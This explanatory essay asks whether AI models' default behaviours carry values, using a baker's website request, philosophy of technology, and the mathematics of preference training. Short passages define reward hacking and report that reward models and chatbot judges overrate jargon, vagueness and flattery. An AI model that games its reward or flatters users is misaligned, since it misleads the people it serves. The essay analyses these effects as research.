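# Do the default behaviours of AI models carry values, and which defaults should developers aim for?

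## What a default is and how a model comes to have one

A default is what an AI model does when neither the developer nor the user has said what they want. The models discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as coding agents that write whole programs from a one-sentence description. People rarely give these models full instructions. They ask for an email, a holiday plan or a website, and the model has to choose the details they left out.

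In that definition, "developer" covers both the company that trains a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and any business that builds a product on it, which Anthropic calls an operator. "Said" refers to instructions that reach the model along with the request. If a company has trained a model to write short paragraphs, they are still a default, because the model writes long ones as soon as somebody asks for them.

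### "Build a website for my bakery"

Suppose a baker types those six words into a coding agent and adds nothing. The request is underspecified, meaning that several different responses would satisfy its wording equally well. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) formalizes this idea for computer code. A task description *d* has a set of feasible interpretations, I(*d*) = {P₁, P₂, ...}, which includes P*, the program the person had in mind. The description is underspecified when the set also contains other programs, and the set for the baker's request is enormous.

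| What the request leaves open | Some answers that would all fit it |
|---|---|
| Language | Text in English, in the language of the neighbourhood, or in both; code in plain HTML, or with JavaScript or PHP |
| Framework (ready-made code to build on) | None; React; a WordPress theme |
| Colours | Cream and brown; a purple gradient; the colours of the shop sign |
| Layout | One long page or several; opening hours at the top, or a large photograph |
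| Tone of the copy | A bare list of breads and prices; a warm family story; puns about dough |
| Accessibility | Text descriptions for every photograph and full keyboard control, or neither |
| Tracking | No visitor statistics; a simple count; an outside analytics service |
| How much to build | A page with the address; or a menu, online ordering, a newsletter and a blog |

Each of these choices is between reasonable options. With a WordPress site, the baker can change the price of a croissant without help, but somebody has to keep the software up to date. A plain HTML page needs almost no upkeep, but the baker may need a programmer (or another session with the agent) to edit it. Online ordering brings in sales, but someone has to handle the orders.

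Anthropic's own products hint at the usual answer for some rows. Its *Frontend Design*, a plugin for its Claude models, is partly meant to steer them away from generic fonts, cookie-cutter components and "predictable purple gradients", presumably because the models tend to produce them. The evidence on how much to build is weaker. A blog post, *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, quotes what it presents as the instructions behind another Anthropic product. These tell the model to ask the user before adding sections or pages because, according to the post, it otherwise tries to help by adding things.

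A model could ask the baker about every choice in the table. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, says Claude should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, but it also counts asking more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault. Whether to ask is therefore another choice the model makes without the user's instruction.

Gaps like the baker's are common. Linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes. Professionals who write long, careful prompts leave gaps too. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a travel assistant prompt that sets the task and tone and forbids handling bookings, but doesn't cover visas or bad weather.

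### What a default is not

Some of what a model does unasked, it would also do when asked not to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on that company's published rules for model behaviour, draws the line by what an instruction can change. Hard rules hold whatever the user or the operator wants: a request for help with a bomb runs into one. Defaults are overridable starting points, the model's "best guess" in the absence of a stated preference. By default the model does not insult people, and a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. (Some defaults give way to a hint and others only to an explicit instruction, but all of them can give way.)

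A default also differs from a limit on what the model can do, and you can again tell them apart by asking for the missing behaviour. Yang and colleagues ran a version of this test on a large scale. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers, describing products), wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task, and checked how often the outputs met the stated and the unstated ones. When a prompt left a requirement out, the rate at which models met it fell by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% at most. If a model meets a requirement only when asked, it has the ability, and the omission is a default. If the bakery site comes without text descriptions for its photographs, the baker can ask for them to find out whether the model was able to write them.

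Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could select a personality called "Nerdy", which placed an instruction before the conversation telling the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". If the model made dough puns under that setting, it was following an instruction rather than showing a default. But the plain, friendly assistant that other users get is also a character, one that the company trained the model to play. It is the default character because nobody in the conversation asked for it.

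When a request can be read in several ways, a model often picks the same reading each time. Richter and Papadakis tested this on MBPP, a set of 378 short Python exercises, using versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They drew ten programs per exercise from each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B) at a usual randomness setting, and counted two programs as the same interpretation if they gave identical outputs on every test input. All ten programs agreed on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and the kind of rewriting.

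For example, one exercise from the original set asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and pieces of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time. The exercise's author wanted the largest whole number, but the description gave no indication of this.

Ten matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem. By the formula Richter and Papadakis use, the chance that the next answer differs could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence, and bringing that limit below 1% would take about 300 samples. With 25 samples, the share of exercises in full agreement fell to between 23.8% and 61.6%. Vague descriptions also produced more varied answers on average than clear ones. A default is therefore best understood as a strong tendency that is sometimes close to certain. A website can vary in many more places than a ten-line function,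 so ten bakery sites will not come out identical. If the finding carries over to websites, it applies to the individual decisions within them.

A model can also make the same wrong guess every time. On 23% to 55% of the rewritten exercises, all ten programs agreed but were wrong, and nothing in the outputs distinguished these cases from the ones where the shared reading was correct. A user who gets the same answer on every try may reasonably conclude that only one answer was possible.

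### The layers that produce a default

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, one fragment at a time. The result is called a base model, which Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes as a supercharged autocomplete with no default personality. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of that kind are common online. A base model will imitate whoever seems to be writing, so in a sense it has no way of its own to build a bakery website. But it has learned from a great many existing websites, and some kinds were far more common than others.

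Researchers found that they could get answers from a base model by formatting text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, so that the most likely continuation was a reply. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, determines what sort of assistant the model becomes and gives it consistent habits. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained the model on chat sessions that people had written as examples. It then hired 40 contractors to rank different responses, and used the rankings to make the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. Companies have since put much more work into the assistant's character. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude with the help of a constitution that has many pages on honesty, warmth, caution and tone.

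Models probably learn much of what counts as a "normal" answer in post-training. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, models almost always met 41.1% of the unstated requirements. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a weather warning. Yang and colleagues attribute this to developers having already built near-universal wishes into the models. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are out of date, but the study's evidence that defaults can change between versions is still relevant. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt did not ask for it. A business with a product built on that model could have seen its output change without changing its own prompt.

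The next layer is the system prompt, a text that the operator places before whatever the user types. ChatGPT's first system prompt began by stating that "Assistant" was a large language model trained by OpenAI. In January 2023 the company changed the opening to address the model as ChatGPT, which gave the character a name. Products also have settings: a choice of personality, standing "custom instructions" that the user writes, a memory of earlier conversations, and plugins. Strictly speaking, a system prompt that bans purple gradients is a developer's instruction, so the gradient-free bakery site that follows is no longer the model's default. But the baker has no way of knowing about the instruction and sees only what the product does when asked for a website, so it is fair to call the result the product's default.

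### Who can see and change them

Users cannot inspect or redo the training of a commercial model, but they can read the company's account of how it wants the model to behave. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its current models do, and says the document covers the model but not other parts of the product. Users often cannot see system prompts either, and Anthropic wants Claude to assume that they may not be able to. Operators can change a default, restrict it, or lock it so that users cannot change it back, for instance by fixing the language Claude replies in.

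Users control the personality settings, the custom instructions and the message itself. A short instruction such as "no purple, no tracking, one page" would change most of the defaults in the bakery table. Researchers use the term steerability for how easily an instruction changes a behaviour, and it is generally high for matters of style. But the baker has to know that there was something to decide. Anyone who opens the page can see its colours but not a tracking script, and a person who has never heard of frameworks is unlikely to ask for a different one.

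### Defaults that somebody chose, and defaults that nobody chose

Some defaults are deliberate policy. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to keep its opinions on abortion and similar disputes to itself unless there is reason to do otherwise, and it explains this in writing, so critics can read the explanation and argue against it.

Other defaults arise without anyone choosing them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word. Training for that personality had unintentionally given higher scores to metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit then spread to conversations in which nobody had selected the personality. OpenAI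 retired the personality and removed the faulty reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. For Codex, its coding agent, it therefore added an instruction against goblins and published a command that let users remove it. Post-training, a product setting and a developer's prompt were all involved in this habit, and, unusually, users could see and edit the prompt.

The goblins were easy to spot because they were strange. A preference for one framework, or for five sections where two would do, looks like ordinary competence, so it could go unnoticed for much longer. The purple gradient is probably another such preference, given that Anthropic offers a plugin to counter it.

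A developer can later adopt a default that it did not originally choose. When training has taught a model something that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and says it may resolve the conflict by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. If it changes the Spec, an unplanned habit becomes policy. A company that notices a habit and does nothing has arguably made a decision too. Anthropic's constitution says of shaping Claude's personality that "even inaction is a kind of action".

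This leaves two questions about the baker's website. The first is whether the choices the model made without being asked carry values or are only style. A gradient looks like a matter of taste, but missing photo descriptions shut out some blind customers, and an analytics service passes on information about everyone who visits. The model may have arrived at all three in much the same way. The second question is which defaults a developer should aim for, given that any model that builds the website has to choose something where the baker gave no instructions.

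## What it means for a default to carry a value

Someone who claims that the choices on the baker's website carry values could mean any of four things:

1. Training rewarded the behaviour, so that a score went up when the model produced pages like this one.
2. The model has a stable preference for it. It makes the same choice however the user words the request, and tends to go back to it after a user has asked for something else.
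3. The response expresses a normative consideration, meaning a thought about what is good, right or owed to people, such as caution or hospitality.
4. The behaviour serves some people's interests over others'.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and a single bakery site could contain an example of each. But it is easy to infer one from another. If raters liked long pages, it seems natural to say that the model wants long pages, and then that it is pushing bakers into having larger websites than they need.

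Suppose raters slightly preferred pages with rounded buttons, so training made such buttons common. The model still drops them as soon as the baker asks for square ones. The buttons express no view, and they leave no customer better or worse off.

Suppose the model indents its code by two spaces because most of the pages it learned from do, and it drifts back to two after a programmer asks for four. This is a stable preference, at least in the thin sense that the model keeps making the same choice. No rater looked at the indentation, and nobody's interests depend on it.

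A line of copy such as "Everyone is welcome at our table" expresses hospitality, even if it appears in only one of ten attempts and no score depends on it.

Leaving out the photo descriptions serves some interests over others, because blind customers get less out of the page than sighted ones. This is true even though the page contains no opinion about blind people and the model may well add the descriptions if asked. Perhaps nobody rewarded the omission either, since a rater who judges a site from a screenshot can't see whether the descriptions are there.

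### The neutrality thesis and its critics

Philosophers were debating whether human-made things can carry values long before chatbots existed. According to the neutrality thesis, only the uses of technology are good or bad, not technology itself. The best-known version is the slogan of the American National Rifle Association, "Guns don't kill, people kill."

In a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the thesis that artefacts have no values. He defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. Bridges and guns have no motives, so on this definition they have no values. Pitt admits that this could look like winning by definition, and he adds two arguments. First, he argues that nobody can find the value in the object. Even if a planner wanted a road bridge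 to keep certain people out, the bridge's height on the blueprint is only a distance, one number among many. Second, an artefact results from many decisions by many people, all of whom had values. Even if those values did somehow get into the object, Pitt thinks, there would be so many that saying so "adds nothing to the discussion".

The bridge example comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner 1986, first published in *Daedalus* in 1980). Around two hundred overpasses on Long Island, New York, are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner, relying on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, says that Moses chose the height to keep out twelve-foot buses, and so the poor and black New Yorkers who normally travelled on them. Historians dispute this account, and philosophers who use the example tend to accept it only for the sake of argument.

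Winner's argument would stand without the Moses example. In the 1880s the owner of a Chicago factory spent about half a million dollars on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. He bought them to break the union that his skilled workers had organized, and he abandoned them after three years, once the union was broken. Winner also describes harm that nobody intended. Buses, buildings and pavements kept many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect.

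The mechanical tomato harvester is the closest of Winner's examples to an AI default. Researchers at the University of California developed it to pick a row of tomatoes in one pass, and agricultural scientists bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the machine. Each harvester cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large growers. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner sees the machine as one more result of agricultural research that had tended to favour large farm businesses for decades, and he knows of nobody who thought it was a plot.

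Kroes and van de Poel (2014) give a more exact critique of the neutrality thesis in *Can technology embody values?*, a chapter of the same collection as Pitt's. They separate the value a thing has for its own sake from the value it has only as a means to something else. Hardly anyone denies that tools have the second kind, so the disagreement is about the first, which they argue a tool's designed features can sometimes give rise to. For example, a sea dike's function is to provide safety from flooding, and engineers design dikes to a safety standard. By contrast, a bread knife can help to keep somebody healthy, but its function is only to cut. A hygrometer, which measures humidity, can help a museum to protect its paintings, but that is not its function either.

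Kroes and van de Poel distinguish between the value designers intend, the value a design embodies, and the value that results when people use it. A speed bump on a racetrack makes nobody safer, but it still has the features that would slow drivers down on a residential street. For a design to embody a value, the designers must have designed it for that value, and the design must be able to deliver it. A photo description on the bakery site meets both conditions, since it exists to tell people what they cannot see.

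The condition about intention has the awkward consequence that a website without photo descriptions embodies no disregard for blind people if nobody meant to exclude them. Miller takes a wider view in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, where one of his examples is early colour film. The film reproduced light skin well and dark skin badly, and photo laboratories set their colours with a standard card that showed a white woman. The effect seems to have been unintended, but Miller argues that it may reveal the makers' tacit judgements about what their users needed.

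Miller also defines value differently, as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, according to how much people desire or care about them or how things ought to be. His definition drops Pitt's link between value and motivation because, he argues, you can value excellence in archery without wanting to practise it or even watch it. It also leaves open whether an object can contain a value, which seems fairer than settling the question by definition.

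Miller answers the complaint that talk of values in artefacts is trivial by pointing out that artefacts last. The New York subway has few lifts and a maze of staircases. Its builders could have made it accessible, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up, so the subway still reflects a judgement about who would be travelling, made by people who have since died. A website is easier to rebuild than a subway, but the baker's framework will probably last as long as her site does, and she may not know that there was a choice of framework.

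Pitt's question about where the value is has a better answer for language models than for bridges. OpenAI used the contractors' rankings for InstructGPT to train a reward model, a model that scores responses. Anyone with access to a reward model can give it two bakery sites that differ in one feature and see which scores higher. Many people still contribute to the result, as Pitt describes, but training has combined their judgements into a single score. That score may or may not amount to a value.

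### The argument from optimisation targets

An optimisation process tries out variations and keeps the ones that increase some quantity. In training, that quantity is the optimisation target. It is whatever training in fact increases, which may differ from what the developer had in mind. The argument that defaults carry values goes like this:

1. A default favours one option over other feasible options.
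2. An optimisation process selected the default.
3. An optimisation target ranks outcomes.
4. So the default carries that ranking.

With Miller's definition, it is a short step from carrying a ranking to carrying a value.

The first premise is close to true by definition. "Favours" has to mean no more than "picks more often", though. A loaded die favours six in this sense. The premise is also equally true of two-space indentation and of missing photo descriptions, so it can't tell us which defaults matter. (Some people go on from here to the claim that no default can be neutral, which is stronger and needs its own defence.)

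The third premise is true by construction when training uses a reward model. The reward model gives each response *y* to a request *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and ranks *y* above *y*′ if *r*(*x*, *y*) > *r*(*x*, *y*′). Training then adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its responses. But ranking responses is not quite the same as ranking outcomes. If two sites look identical but one sends visitors' data to an analytics company, a score based on appearance will be the same for both.

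Pretraining teaches a model to rank continuations by how well they match what people wrote. If a model uses a certain framework because it was common in the training data, its default carries a ranking of what is likely. This is not a value on Miller's definition, because the ranking isn't based on what anyone desires or thinks ought to be so. The reasons people had for choosing the data might involve values, but that would need a separate argument.

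Averaging raises another problem for the conclusion. Suppose four out of five requests for a website come from software firms, which would rate a site with a framework 8 out of 10 and a plain page 5. The rest come from small shops, which would rate the framework 4 and the plain page 7. If the model has a single habit for everybody, training favours the framework, because it averages 7.2 and the plain page 5.4. The baker then gets a framework too, although every shop in the example would prefer the plain page. A model can use the word "bakery" to treat shops differently, and good training would reward it for doing so. To the extent that it doesn't, the baker's default carries a ranking that comes mostly from software firms.

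### By-products

The second premise is the weakest. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a famous objection to a similar habit of thought in their own field. A dome set on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces where the arches meet. In St Mark's in Venice, these spaces are a by-product of holding up the dome, though mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted them. Gould and Lewontin called the spaces spandrels and argued that features of living things can also be by-products. A biologist therefore can't assume that selection favoured a feature just because the animal has it.

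Training can give a model a default that no rater cared about. For example, raters might reward websites that look complete, and the model might learn to add a newsletter form because complete-looking sites often have one. A reward for one kind of answer can also change others, because the same parameters produce all of them. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, for instance, spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

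One correct reply to the argument from optimisation targets is that by-products can still help some people and harm others. As Kroes and van de Poel point out, cars pollute because of how engineers design them, though no engineer is aiming for pollution. The buildings that shut out disabled people are similar. But this reply only supports the claim that a default serves some interests over others, while the argument was supposed to show something about where the default came from.

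Another reply is that what a score ignores can also be informative. If sites with and without photo descriptions got the same score, the target ranked them as equally good, and a blind customer could reasonably object to that. The equal scores explain why training didn't correct the missing descriptions, but not why they were missing in the first place. That may be because many existing websites lack them.

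A by-product can also become a choice later. Once a developer knows that its model puts newsletter forms on bakery sites and releases the next version without changing this, it has accepted the behaviour, whatever its origin. If the by-product keeps causing harm, the developer's lack of intent gradually stops being an excuse.

None of these replies establishes the second premise as a general claim. Anyone who applies it to a particular default has to show that training scored the feature itself, not just that training produced a model with the habit. Otherwise, their claim is really about effects or responsibility.

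### The target the developer meant and the one it got

Even when training did score the feature, the scores may not reflect what the developer wanted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes two forms of this problem. In reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Goodhart's law is the more general observation that an indicator becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, when universities judge scientists by how many papers they publish, scientists publish more papers, but the quality probably falls.

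With the bakery site, this could happen at several stages. The developer wants sites that are good for the people who ask for them, but the raters it hires have only a few minutes to compare two screenshots. The reward model learns to predict the raters' choices and gets some of them wrong. The language model then learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including sites it scores highly by mistake. The final target may be something like a site that impresses a person who looks at it for two minutes and doesn't own a bakery.

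What the developer wanted may itself be unclear. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that there are significant differences between aligning an AI with people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what they actually choose), ideal preferences, interests, or values. The baker gave a six-word instruction, and she may intend to sell more bread. If someone shows her two drafts, her revealed preference may be for the one with the large animated photograph, but her interest might lie in a page she can update herself at five in the morning. A developer that trains on which draft people pick has chosen revealed preferences, even if it thought it was just measuring quality.

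A defender of the argument can accept all of this and reply that the optimisation target is, by definition, what training actually increased, so the default carries that target's ranking, whatever the developer intended. This reply is fair, but it creates two problems. First, you can no longer learn which values a default carries by reading the developer's model specification. Second, the argument may become circular. If the only evidence for the actual target is the model's behaviour, then "the default carries the target's ranking" means only that the model does what it does, since any behaviour maximises something. Avoiding this requires evidence about the target from another source, such as the raters' instructions, the reward model's scores, or a second training run with a different reward.

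The gap also matters for which account of embodied values is right. On Kroes and van de Poel's account, the actual target can't put a value into the model if nobody intended it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) warn in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that intended values may be lost too, because machine learning may lead systems to adapt in ways that "disembody" them. Miller's account is more useful here. Like the colour film, a reward model that favours impressive screenshots may reveal a tacit judgement, in this case about what website owners need, and that judgement can be wrong even if nobody decided on it.

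### Ranking and valuing

A critic could also object that ranking things doesn't imply valuing them. A coin-sorting machine puts large coins above small ones and doesn't value anything, so why should a language model be different?

Heylighen gives the fullest version of this objection. Living things must keep themselves alive, and natural selection has given them ways to tell what helps them from what harms them. An animal spits out a bitter berry because animals that swallowed such berries tended to die. A language model has nothing comparable at stake. It stops if the power fails, and it does nothing to restore the power. Training does select among its responses, but for how useful they are to others. Heylighen concludes that current AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values".

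This is a strong argument against the idea that the model cares about its defaults, though it depends on the contestable view that only self-maintaining things can have values of their own. It is much weaker against the other claims. A school's marking scheme has no desires, but if it gives a fifth of the marks for neat handwriting, pupils will learn to write neatly, and anyone with an injured hand will do worse. We can say what the scheme rewards, and argue about whether it should, without asking whether it has a mind. Heylighen defines values broadly as "systematic preferences", and thinks that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. In that sense a steady default can be a value, or at least a sign of one, and most of his objection applies only to a more demanding sense of the word.

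The coin sorter still shows that a ranking need not reflect a value. It ranks coins by size because someone needed them in order, and the ranking reflects no view that large coins are better. A score made from human preferences is different because it records what some people liked. This leaves a narrower conclusion than the original, that a default carries a value from training if training scored that feature and the scores reflected what somebody cared about. For many defaults, nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows whether either condition holds.

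### Four checks for a default

Four checks cover most of what to look at when someone claims that a particular default carries a value, or that it is only style.

The first question is where the default came from. A developer can give its reward model pairs of bakery sites that differ only in, say, the number of sections, and see whether the longer one scores higher. It can also compare versions of the model from before and after a stage of training. Outsiders usually have to rely on what the company publishes. Knowing a default's origin doesn't show whether the default is good, since training also rewards plainly desirable behaviour, such as spelling the baker's name correctly.

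Another test is whether the default persists when a user asks for the opposite. A tester can make the request in plain words, generate twenty websites, count how many comply, and then continue the conversation to see whether the default returns. If it does, and the model is able to do what was asked, that is evidence of a stable preference. A default that disappears at the first request is weaker evidence of a preference, but it may still be harmful. The model may add photo descriptions whenever someone asks for them, but most bakers will never ask, so their sites will lack them.

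It also helps to change one thing and see what else changes. Suppose the model puts a cookie notice on the site. If this expresses concern for visitors' privacy, the model should also be reluctant to add an analytics script that the baker didn't request. If it adds both, it more likely copied them from other websites. Another test is to request a plainer design and check the rest of the page. If only the colours change, the default was probably a matter of taste, but if the photo descriptions and allergy information also disappear, the model interpreted "plainer" more broadly than the baker intended.

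The last check is to list the people the default affects and ask, for each of them, whether another feasible option would have been better. The list includes everyone who will have to deal with the site, even if they never see the conversation, such as the baker, her customers, blind customers in particular, whoever maintains the code, and the companies whose services the site depends on. Nearly every choice suits some people more than others, so a difference alone is not an injustice. It becomes more serious when the same people lose out each time and have no good reason to accept it. An analytics script on one bakery's site is a small thing, but a coding agent may make the same choice for thousands of shops, much as one design of harvester changed a whole industry.

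These checks can give different results for the same default. The analytics script might be a leftover from common templates, unconnected to anything else on the page, that the model removes as soon as the baker objects. But while it was on the page, it would still send her customers' data to another company.

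## How training turns a reward into a habit

The first thing to check about a default is whether it was scored during training. That depends on where developers get their scores and how training uses them. Both the scoring and the training can amplify a mild preference among raters until the model acts on it nearly every time.

### From comparisons to scores

Preference training starts with a rater, who may be a person or sometimes an AI model, reading a request and two responses (two drafts of the bakery site, say) and picking the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and trains a reward model to predict them. As before, *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for a response *y* to a request *x*.

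Developers usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. As Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the probability that a rater prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂ is:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 62%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 7 means nothing without the alternative's score. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

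The reward model's training data records which draft raters chose, but not why. Suppose raters kept choosing drafts with the opening hours at the top, and those drafts also happened to be longer. Position and length then explain the choices equally well, so the reward model may learn to give higher scores for either.

### From scores to behaviour

The developer then trains the assistant itself. It starts from a reference model, usually the version that has already learned from example conversations. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process can end in strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the developer also charges a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, state the objective in its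 standard form:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- π is the assistant in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers request *x* with response *y*.
- π_ref is the reference model.
- E[...] is the average over the training requests and the assistant's own responses to them.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant has moved. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the assistant's responses, and it is zero when the two models behave identically.
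- β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution, which Zhang and colleagues credit to earlier work by Rafailov and others:

π∗(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the solution by rearranging it to express *r* in terms of π∗ and substituting that into the objective. For each request, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π∗). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π∗.

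Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) is the odds that a rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂, so the assistant's new odds of giving *y*₁ rather than *y*₂ are its old odds multiplied by the 1/β power of the raters' odds.

Suppose the reference model puts a newsletter form on half of its bakery sites, and raters choose the site with the form 62% of the time. With β = 1, the trained assistant would add the form 62% of the time, matching the raters' choices. With β = 0.1, the raters' odds of about 1.65 to 1 become about 148 to 1, and the form appears on more than 99% of sites, even though no rater felt strongly about it and more than a third of their choices went against it.

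Real training only approximates this optimum, and developers often stop well before reaching it. But for any β below 1, training still pushes towards turning a preference held by a majority into something the model does almost every time.

### When two answers are equally good

If two responses have the same score, the formula keeps their relative odds the same. A reference model that picks one of them 60% of the time and the other 40% should still do so after training. Zhang and colleagues argue that real raters shift these odds because they have a typicality bias, meaning they tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have found that people like things more just from having been exposed to them, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better.

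To put the bias into the mathematics, they write the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

r_true is how useful the response really is. The middle term stands for familiarity, since a model trained on a huge amount of text gives common phrasing a higher probability. The coefficient α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. The last term, ε(x), is noise that depends only on the request.

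Now substitute this reward into the solution. The familiarity term becomes exp(α · log π_ref(y | x) / β), which is the same as π_ref(y | x) raised to the power α/β. The noise multiplies every response to a request by the same amount, so it cancels. What remains is:

π∗(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, so common answers take share from rare ones. For example, if two equally good colour schemes for the bakery start at 60% (cream and brown) and 40% (deep blue), and α/β = 4, the exponent is 5. Since 0.6⁵ is about 0.078 and 0.4⁵ is about 0.010, the shares after training are 88% and 12%.

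Those numbers are invented, but they also show the limit of the effect. For deep blue to tie, its true reward would have to be about 2β higher. If β is 0.1, that advantage is so small that only about 55 in 100 raters judging on quality alone would pick blue. So typicality bias has little effect when one answer is clearly better, but it settles near-ties, and many of the choices on the baker's site are near-ties.

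Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each response was under two base models. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. If one response was more typical by one standard deviation, the odds that raters had judged it more helpful were 42% to 47% higher. The estimates of α from all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, were somewhat lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

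This is good evidence that the raters' choices leaned towards typical text, but weaker evidence that familiarity was the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer writing may also be more probable. You also can't put 0.57 straight into the exponent, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If you take the per-token estimate literally, the effect shrinks as responses get longer, and for 200-token answers with β = 0.1 the exponent would be only about 1.03.

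A second test covered four more preference datasets and five base models. The base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the alternative 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the test can't rule out that the more probable responses were better. In one dataset, GPT-4 judged the responses instead of a person.

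Tülu 3, an open family of models with published checkpoints from each stage of training, shows how much of the loss of variety preference training might explain. Zhang and colleagues had each checkpoint continue poems and measured how much the continuations differed. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, but about 70% of the total loss happened before it began, so the raters' taste can't explain that part. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can also leave outputs more varied than they should be, depending on the model and the dataset.

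The lost variety is still there if you ask for it, which makes the narrow output a default and not an inability. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model that was asked five times for a joke about cars told the same pun about a fork in the road five times. Asked to give five jokes along with their probabilities, it produced five different ones. (When many people use the same few models, such habits add up to a homogenisation of what gets written and built.)

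### What reward models overpay for

A reward model gives too much weight to a feature if the feature raises an answer's score by more than people think it is worth. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three chatbots used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

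Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They scored the list higher than the paragraph 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the disagreement was lowest there, at about 15% of pairs. An assistant that answers everything in bullet points may therefore have accurately learned what people like, at least as they express it when comparing two answers to a one-sentence question.

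For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs, typically because the models scored the jargon-laden or vague answer higher. People chose flattering answers about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often, but chatbots acting as judges chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer that replaces human raters with a chatbot to save money could end up with a more flattering assistant.

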